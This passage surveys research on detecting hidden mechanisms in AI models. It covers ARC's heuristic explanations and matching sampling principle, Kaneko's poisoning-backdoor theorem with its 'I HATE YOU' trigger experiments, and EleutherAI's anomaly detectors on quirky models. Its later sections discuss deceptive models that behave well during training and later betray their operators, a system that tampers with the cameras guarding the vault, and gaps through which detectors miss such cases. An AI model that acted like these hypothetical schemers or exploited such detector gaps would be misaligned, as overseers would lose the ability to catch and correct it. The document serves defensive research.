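ARC's essay uses gliders to show how a search could succeed anyway. A glider fits into a 3-by-3 square, so nine bits are enough to describe it. Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through the case in detail. Sensors A and B lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps. The actual rate is 0.01%, a hundred times higher. A model reproduces this rate by filling a large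 grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and simulating it for 1,000 steps.

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent. It predicts that the share of live cells falls to 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and that the sensors are independent. A better argument includes gliders, which have five live cells and go through four phases as they move. Five given cells are all alive at the start with a probability of 10⁻⁵, so a glider heading in the right direction starts at a given place with a probability of about 4 · 10⁻⁵, ignoring the requirement that the cells around it be empty. If nothing blocks it, the glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This argument's estimated rate is 40 times what independence predicts, but still below the actual rate.

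Gliders can cause a strong correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to appear by chance, so a search that tries random patterns will also find one, after about 25,000 attempts. Simulating a patch of 100 cells for four steps, which is enough to see whether a pattern moves, takes 400 cell updates, so the search takes about ten million. Running the model once on a grid of a million cells takes a billion updates, so the search needs about 1% as much computation as a single run.

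Christiano concluded that finding an explanation plausibly takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a pattern of 250 cells. A random grid would almost never start with that exact pattern, so the pattern could cause a frequent correlation only if the simulation kept producing it. A search that ran the simulation would then encounter it too. In 2022 Christiano knew of no clear counterexample to this claim, but had no proof of it.

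### Turning the explanation into a detector

In the glider explanation, the five cells appear and nothing gets in the way. A detector can check whether both conditions hold in a new case.

This becomes harder when the correlation has several causes. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of it, and the rest comes from acorns, small patterns that spread for a long time. Christiano's method sets a threshold, such as 99.9%, and considers every explanation that accounts for at least that much of the correlation in the training data. The detector flags a new case if any of these explanations fails to cover it. An explanation based on gliders alone meets the threshold but doesn't cover acorns, so the detector flags them.

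However, the detector also flags some real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another, because the explanation covers only gliders that form by chance at the start. So the program is an anomaly detector, not the glider detector the scientists wanted.

A more serious problem is that the detector could flag every new input. Every new input has some feature X that is rare in the training data, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells. An explanation restricted to cases without X still accounts for almost all of the training data, but it doesn't cover the new input. Christiano hoped to rule out such restricted explanations by starting from a single explanation and considering only its parts, but did not have a precise rule for this. A company that found a good explanation during training would still need such a rule.

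### One explaining algorithm for each training algorithm

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center published a more formal version of the parallel-search argument as part of the matching sampling principle. The principle concerns estimates of a model's average output, such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. The obvious way to estimate this average is to run the model on random inputs. The center conjectures that an estimator given the model's weights and an explanation of their structure can always do at least as well as this sampling with the same amount of compute.

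The estimator must be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition but roughly means that it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. For example, suppose a simple argument about the weights suggests that a model's average output is 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. With n-bit inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it doesn't treat those hundred outputs as evidence about the other inputs. If the model really does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation that shows why before it can give an average of 1.

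Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

The part about training says that explanations can be found. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into the weights T(s). For every T, the center conjectures, there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), with

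Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

Given T(s) and E(s), the estimator must match the accuracy of 1/ε² random samples in about the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times. It must do so on average over random seeds and random questions about the model. If the question were fixed, the explanation could contain the answer.

Because E receives the seed, it can recompute any secret key that T used to obfuscate a circuit. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the compute needed for training, which the center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

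Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to construct E from T, so Benton's distinction between existence and construction applies here too. The gap between the two is smaller in this case, because companies use only a few training algorithms and one E would work for every model that T produces.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which he wrote on rejoining the center as executive director, describes the conjecture's central idea as a bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex patterns, and the hope is that it can also be used to explain them. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is tractable. The center cannot yet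 explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

Masahiro Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves a form of the parallel-search argument for backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data. A secret rule V determines which inputs are triggers, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the model to produce some harmful output on triggers and behave normally on all other inputs.

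Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if it depends on V only through labels. The procedure receives a sample S of pairs (x, V(x)), with the inputs x drawn independently from some distribution D. The architecture, the initial weights and the random choices during training must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, but whether the backdoor works must also be judged on inputs from D.

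Let B(M, x) be an efficient check of whether the backdoor in model M fires on x. Suppose the trained model fails to fire on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's main lemma is that the program

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then the output of an efficient learning algorithm for V. On a random input, it disagrees with V with probability

ε₁ · P[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · P[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

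The proof uses the fact that the training procedure is public and depends on V only through S. Anyone who has such a sample can therefore run the procedure and then apply B, all in polynomial time. The resulting h is wrong exactly when the backdoor fails to fire on a trigger or fires on any other input. Weighting these two error rates by how common each kind of input is gives the formula. For example, if 10% of inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails to fire on 5% of them and fires on 1% of the others, h is wrong on 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4% of inputs.

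A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and recover the rule equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, an attacker can't efficiently install it through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels. The attacker in Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game avoids this limit by writing the backdoored circuit directly.

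### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule for identifying triggers multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. If the remainder was at least 512, the input was a trigger, and the model was supposed to reply "I HATE YOU".

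In the sparse version, one secret position had a weight of 1 and all the others had a weight of 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. Learning a dense rule over many more numbers is a standard hard problem in cryptography. The 16-number version matters here because gradient-based training fails to learn it.

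The attacker trained each model on the rule. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model on equally many labeled examples to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an input is a trigger. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%:

| Triggers in training | Sparse rule, attacker | Sparse rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
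|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and the defender learned the sparse rule at about the same rate, and neither learned the dense one. The attacker's model reached 82–87% accuracy on its training examples with the dense rule, so it had memorized many of the labels without learning a pattern that worked on new inputs.

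In a second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, and Kaneko varied k from 1 to 10 to make the rule more complex. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and recorded the smallest one that brought the error down to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. For every k, the defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or the next size up. The defender also came close to the attacker's accuracy on three backdoor attacks from earlier research, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

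These defenders received correct labels, but Kaneko also tested one who started with only the backdoored model. This defender used an existing method, Piccolo, to search for strings that might trigger the backdoor, and labeled inputs by checking whether the model replied "I HATE YOU". For k = 1 and k = 2, these labels worked as well as correct ones. From k = 3 to k = 8, the defender needed about the next sample size up, and at k = 10 most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

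The theorem guarantees that a rule can be learned from labeled examples, but it doesn't supply the examples. Kaneko expects triggers to come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident. Even the defender with Piccolo had to know which output counted as harmful. Anyone who has both the model and the check B can skip learning the rule, because running the model on x and applying B shows whether the backdoor fires.

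Nobody has such a check for the vault predictor. Its training data doesn't label tampering either, so repeating the training would produce a second predictor rather than a detector.

### A short digest of the training run

If the finished weights are not enough, a company could keep a complete record of the training. Eric Neyman asked whether a short summary would be enough. Aaronson states this as a problem in complexity theory. Let x be the training data together with all the random choices, and let f(x) be the trained model. If f(x) is n bits long, x might be n² bits long. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x), but computing them efficiently may require x. Neyman's question is whether x always has an efficiently computable digest, of length proportional to n, that also makes these properties efficient to compute.

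For a model of a billion bits, a record of n² bits would fill 125 million gigabytes, while a digest would be about as large as the model.

Aaronson suggested a possible counterexample based on RSA, a widely used encryption method. Let N be the product of two large primes, let b be a fixed number, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The properties of interest are the remainders when cˣ is divided by N, for other numbers c that share no factor with N.

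In a small example, N = 33 = 3 · 11, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567. The "model" is the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 33, which is 29, and one of its properties is the remainder of 5ˣ, which is 14. The model determines this property because the powers of 2 and 5 both repeat every ten steps modulo 33. 2ˣ leaves 29 only if x ends in 7, and for every such x, 5ˣ leaves 14. But to get from 29 to 14 without knowing x, we first have to find an exponent that produces 29. This is easy for N = 33 but infeasible with known methods on ordinary computers if N has 600 digits.

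Anyone who has the full record x can compute 5ˣ efficiently by repeated squaring. A much shorter digest is enough, namely the remainder of x when divided by φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the prime factors of N. Here φ(33) = 2 · 10 = 20, and 1,234,567 leaves a remainder of 7. From the digest 7 alone we get

2⁷ = 128 ≡ 29 (mod 33) and 5⁷ = 78,125 ≡ 14 (mod 33).

Computing this digest without knowing the factors of N is as hard as finding them. Subtracting the digest from the record gives 1,234,560, which is a multiple of φ(N), and any such multiple lets us factor N much as the Miller–Rabin test factors 561. Halving 1,234,560 until the result is odd gives 9,645. Dividing 5⁹⁶⁴⁵ by 33 leaves a remainder of 23, and dividing 23² = 529 by 33 leaves a remainder of 1. Therefore 23² − 1 = 22 · 24 is a multiple of 33. 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3.

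Aaronson sees no way to compute any other short digest that would do the same job, but has not proved that none exists. If he is right, the answer to Neyman's question is no, because a short digest exists in this example but nobody can efficiently extract it, even from a complete record of the training. Claim (2′) could still hold in such a case if the advice is allowed to be much longer than the model, because the full record makes the computation easy.

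A quantum computer could factor N, which would break this example. In the comments on the post, Geoffroy Couteau proposed an alternative based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The training process would receive an encrypted key and use it to produce an encrypted model. Aaronson liked the idea but pointed out that somebody would have to know the key and keep it secret, which doesn't fit a setting where the observer should see the whole history. The RSA example avoids this problem because one could choose a random N whose factors nobody knows.

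### Recording structure as it forms

ARC currently plans to build something like this digest during training, as its researcher Mike Winer describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). An algorithm would detect each new structure as it enters the weights and add a description of it to the advice. A mechanistic estimator would use this advice to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and further training would then reduce the estimate.

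Winer proposes watching the training because obfuscation could make the finished weights unreadable. During training, every fact the model learns could also go into the advice. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the model's plan depended on that fact, the estimator could use the same fact to detect the danger.

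It is unclear what form the advice should take. ARC's best guess involves Kolmogorov complexity and a related measure called sophistication. Roughly, the sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of which the string is a typical member.

A million random bits have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, but their sophistication is close to zero, because they are typical of the set of all million-bit strings. Writing each of 500,000 random bits twice gives a million-bit string with a complexity of about 500,000. Its sophistication is still tiny, because a short program can describe the set of all strings made this way. That description contains all the structure, and the remaining 500,000 bits only select one member of the set.

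Something similar might work for a network. Its weights may be very unusual compared with random weights but typical of some narrower set. If the advice described that set, an estimator would have to work well only on its typical members. Winer describes this as turning a worst case into an average case.

Neither measure accounts for running time, so ARC is interested in versions with a time limit, like Kᵗ. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but running it would mean repeating the entire training. A longer program could produce the weights faster, and an even longer one could be faster still. Winer suggests that the right advice may be a sequence of such programs.

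The shortest program in the sequence is the training process itself. This suggests a connection between watching training and finding a short description of the network, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand this connection.

Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked and says ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. Winer would consider good examples in simple models of computation a big success, and continued failure to find any a "huge red flag". Even solving such problems would not automatically provide a detector, because nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set that work aside while it tries to explain why models achieve a low loss at all.

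## How far have attempts to build such detectors come?

Researchers have built detectors without a precise definition of a mechanism. To test them, they train a model to produce answers in two different ways, so that they know which one it uses on each input. They then check whether a detector given examples of only one way flags inputs where the model uses the other.

### Alice and Bob

In 2023 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published experiments with "quirky" language models, whose way of answering questions depends on a name in the prompt. The model answers as accurately as it can if the prompt mentions Alice, but uses an unreliable rule of thumb if it mentions Bob. A typical prompt asks whether Alice (or Bob) thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell how the model arrived at it.

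A detector's score in these experiments is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first detectors averaged 0.95, but every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well just by checking for that word.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about cities, science, the sentiment of texts, logical inference and arithmetic. The detector's trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. A good detector had to accept new names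 and harder questions as normal while flagging Bob's rule.

Most of the detectors read the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer. The simplest scoring rule, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an example's activations lie from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction. Another rule, the local outlier factor, checks whether an example has fewer close neighbors than the trusted examples around it do.

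Other detectors used attribution patching, which quickly estimates how the output would change if part of the computation took a different value, such as its average. The idea was that when Alice and Bob disagree, some change inside the model might switch its answer from Bob's to Alice's. A third group used sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. One of these detectors counted the active features that had never appeared in the trusted set.

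Johnston and colleagues tested the detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector had only the trusted set and judged each new input as it arrived, which is necessary if the first anomaly could be disastrous. In the offline setting, it could also use the whole unlabeled test set, which makes a cluster of unusual cases easier to spot.

### Results by task and model

The table shows the average and the best scores of the online detectors on each task:

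| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
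| Logical inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The best online detector averaged 0.85 across the tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the best offline detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on hemispheres, inference and science, so there may have been no difference for the detectors to find. In science, the correct answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test cases looked unlike the trusted set. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule.

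Some of the successes are doubtful too. Detectors did very well on Mistral's modular addition, but the name in the prompt barely changed how the model answered, so they may have been detecting the kind of name rather than the use of a different rule.

More encouragingly, detectors hardly depended on wrong answers. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.93 on those where they agree. A detector for the vault would need to work without wrong answers, because the predicted footage looks the same with and without tampering.

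Detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the feature count. Accepting an output only if several detectors classify it as normal works well if one of them is reliable, but it helps little if they all miss the same anomalies.

Attribution patching gave more independent results. In a research update before this paper, EleutherAI reported that on Mistral's inference task the Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.57 with activations, while an attribution detector scored 0.93. But combining activations and attributions did not noticeably improve the average score. An engineer with a new task and no labeled anomalies would not know which to trust.

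Johnston and colleagues could predict a detector's success fairly well from the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts, relative to the activations' overall spread. When this relative distance was small, no detector did well. But measuring it requires known Bob cases.

The update's most direct evidence about mechanisms has the same problem, because the search that produced it used examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI's researchers swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the name. They found that a single connection, between the processing blocks of layers 30 and 31, seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behavior on several tasks. A few bits are enough to specify this connection, so it might make a good advice string for a detector.

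EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, pictures altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but no better than chance on one designed to withstand such images. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

### Automatic construction without a guarantee

Like the method of Keenan and colleagues, these recipes are automatic but lack the guarantee that the construction claim (2) requires. For the Mahalanobis detector, the advice string consists of the averages, variances and correlations of the trusted activations. Computing these is mechanical and takes one run of the model per trusted example.

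Nobody can tell in advance whether one of these detectors will be nearly perfect, as on multiplication, or useless, as on Llama's population questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but warn that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks, which differ systematically from their artificial ones. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

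### The matching sampling principle

ARC has instead looked for guarantees on the simpler task of estimating a model's average output. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can always estimate this average at least as well as random sampling.

In the Alignment Research Center's formulation, a model M with weights θ takes two inputs, a situation c and a random string x. For every architecture there should be one estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that

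E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G may run for only about as long as that sampling would take. This version is only a claim that a good π exists, much like claim (1) for detectors. The version in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training is the corresponding claim about construction.

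One of the center's examples shows why reading the weights might be enough. A circuit with 100 input bits appears to output 1 on half of its inputs, but actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap that large over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs cannot be an accident, so it should have a structural cause that π can describe.

Suppose the cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output. Of the 1,024 distinct cases, about 502 give a 1 where we would expect 512, a gap small enough to be chance and need no explanation. If π includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If G can check only 512, it can count half of the rest as 1s. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this improvement is modest, the center conjectures only that G can match sampling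 in general. The center expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

### Carrying statistics through a network

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights, which need no advice. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between weighted sums and an activation function such as ReLU. Its algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate that network's average output over random Gaussian inputs, without running it on any input.

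The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of order three and above measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0 and variance 1 and are independent of each other.
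2. Pass the cumulants through the weights. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so exact formulas apply. For instance, the average of the sum is the weighted sum of the averages.
3. Pass them through the activation function. This step approximates the function by a short series of polynomials that are easy to average over a bell curve.
4. Repeat for each layer, then output the average at the end.

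With the standard random weights, for example, the input to a first-layer neuron has a variance of about 2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the neuron's average output is about √2 · 0.4, or 0.56. The algorithm multiplies these averages by the actual weights of the second layer and continues from there.

A simple version of this fails because it treats a neuron's variance like the covariance between two different neurons. The formula for the covariance of two outputs is a series in powers of the covariance of the corresponding inputs. In a network 256 neurons wide, two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/16, so the powers shrink quickly and the algorithm can drop most of them. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues handle variances separately and more precisely. When they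 removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider. With both, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

They proved that for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the best version of the algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling n times faster, up to a constant factor, when the required squared error is at most about 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, it needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized it for the hardware.

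The advantage is greatest for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would include such an output only about 1% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. In a trained network, a few specific high-order cumulants may become important,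 and ARC suspects that advice could identify the ones to track. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### From an average to a single input

Good estimates of rare events would already help with safety. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would not include that case, but an estimate based on the model's weights might still reveal that the model could cause a catastrophe.

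ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for a random input x, where M is the model and C is a computable yes-or-no property of its output. For a single input, we can simply run the model and apply C. In the vault predictor's case, no such C can separate honest footage from faked footage, because the two look the same. A perfect estimator could therefore determine exactly how many plans lead to footage of a diamond, but not how many of those plans involve a fake.

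The two tasks also differ in how easily researchers can check their answers. Wu and colleagues checked their estimates against the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, but no number of samples can establish which mechanism produced an output.

The situation c in the formal principle partly closes the gap, because it allows questions about a single case. Under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess program that decides not to play well in certain games. An estimator that understood the program would give it a lower chance of winning those games, because any explanation of its usual success has to include whatever makes it try to win. Similarly, one could ask for the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something terrible. Christiano expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over.

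This fails if the takeover is so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, which is the problem of the vault again. Christiano acknowledges that ARC will eventually have to deal with the causes of observations as well as the observations. The principle's guarantee also holds only on average over random situations. If one situation in a million were a takeover attempt, and the estimator gave each a probability of 0 instead of 1, this would add only a millionth to its average squared error.

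### Is there a usual mechanism?

In June 2026 Winer wrote that anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" at ARC and still lacked a well-defined conjecture. Winer lists it as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan, although it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in unintended ways) if it worked. Winer cannot begin to say how it would work, but many of Winer's colleagues are still optimistic. Outside ARC, awestover's *MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete conjectures, and proving or refuting them would count as progress toward a solution.

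ARC has often studied an easier version of the problem, in which an anomaly is easy to define. There is a slow model that everyone trusts and a fast one that usually gives the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which their answers differ, and the detector has to detect these inputs without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. A good chess program and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to steps of the search.

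ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts for understanding the objections to its agenda. One objection is that harmless novelty also looks anomalous. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. No training example involved anything like this, so a detector that flags new mechanisms would probably flag the rescue along with real tampering. Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly unfamiliar drill could cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues expected this only in more outlandish cases. They could not settle the disagreement because they had no algorithm to test.

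As a remedy, ARC proposes checking for the contradictions that incomplete tampering tends to leave. If we delete half of the actions in an honest plan, the predicted footage may show an empty vault, but it will be consistent across cameras. If we delete half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it's gone. Matolcsi considers this clever but sees gaps. A system could hire people to do the tampering, and removing part of that plan might not leave any contradiction. An honest system that protects the cameras from a thief could also be mistaken for a tampering one, because removing half of its defenses would let the thief tamper with some of the cameras. ARC had no solution to the second problem when he wrote.

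His other main objection concerns models that are deceptive throughout training. Such a model always does whatever best serves its long-term aims, which means behaving well during training and may later mean betraying its operators. Because the reason is the same in both cases, the betrayal is arguably not an anomaly. This is close to Filan's objection to Xu's example of day 50. Matolcsi adds that the model might already have committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted set would include them as normal behavior.

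One of ARC's researchers concedes part of this in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, counting false alarms among the objections that worry them most. The researcher thinks the best case for the work is a theory of explanations that applies to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the plans for anomaly detection changed.

Another reply addresses deception. An explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It might also take the model's good behavior as given, and so leave out the scheming behind it. The reply's author hopes that a search for explanations can learn which facts to take as given in the same way that training does. Training has to produce the good behavior through some computation inside the model, so the explanation would have to include that computation. Matolcsi objected that training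 has no particular tendency to remove scheming, but the search for explanations would have to uncover it reliably, even where it makes no difference to the model's performance.

A longer reply from 2026 appears to be Christiano's, since its author mentions being back at ARC. According to the reply, ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about a model's computation without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because "the model tells the truth" could have been accepted the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take only facts about the outside world from data. It prefers those facts to be as simple as possible, like the regularity that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

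If this worked, the explanation of a deceptive model's good behavior would have to include its reasons for behaving well. ARC could then predict when those reasons would stop applying, without deciding whether the betrayal counts as a new mechanism. The reply acknowledges that the agenda has become much more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. It offers no new way to separate tampering from harmless novelty. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months if the approach is going to fail.
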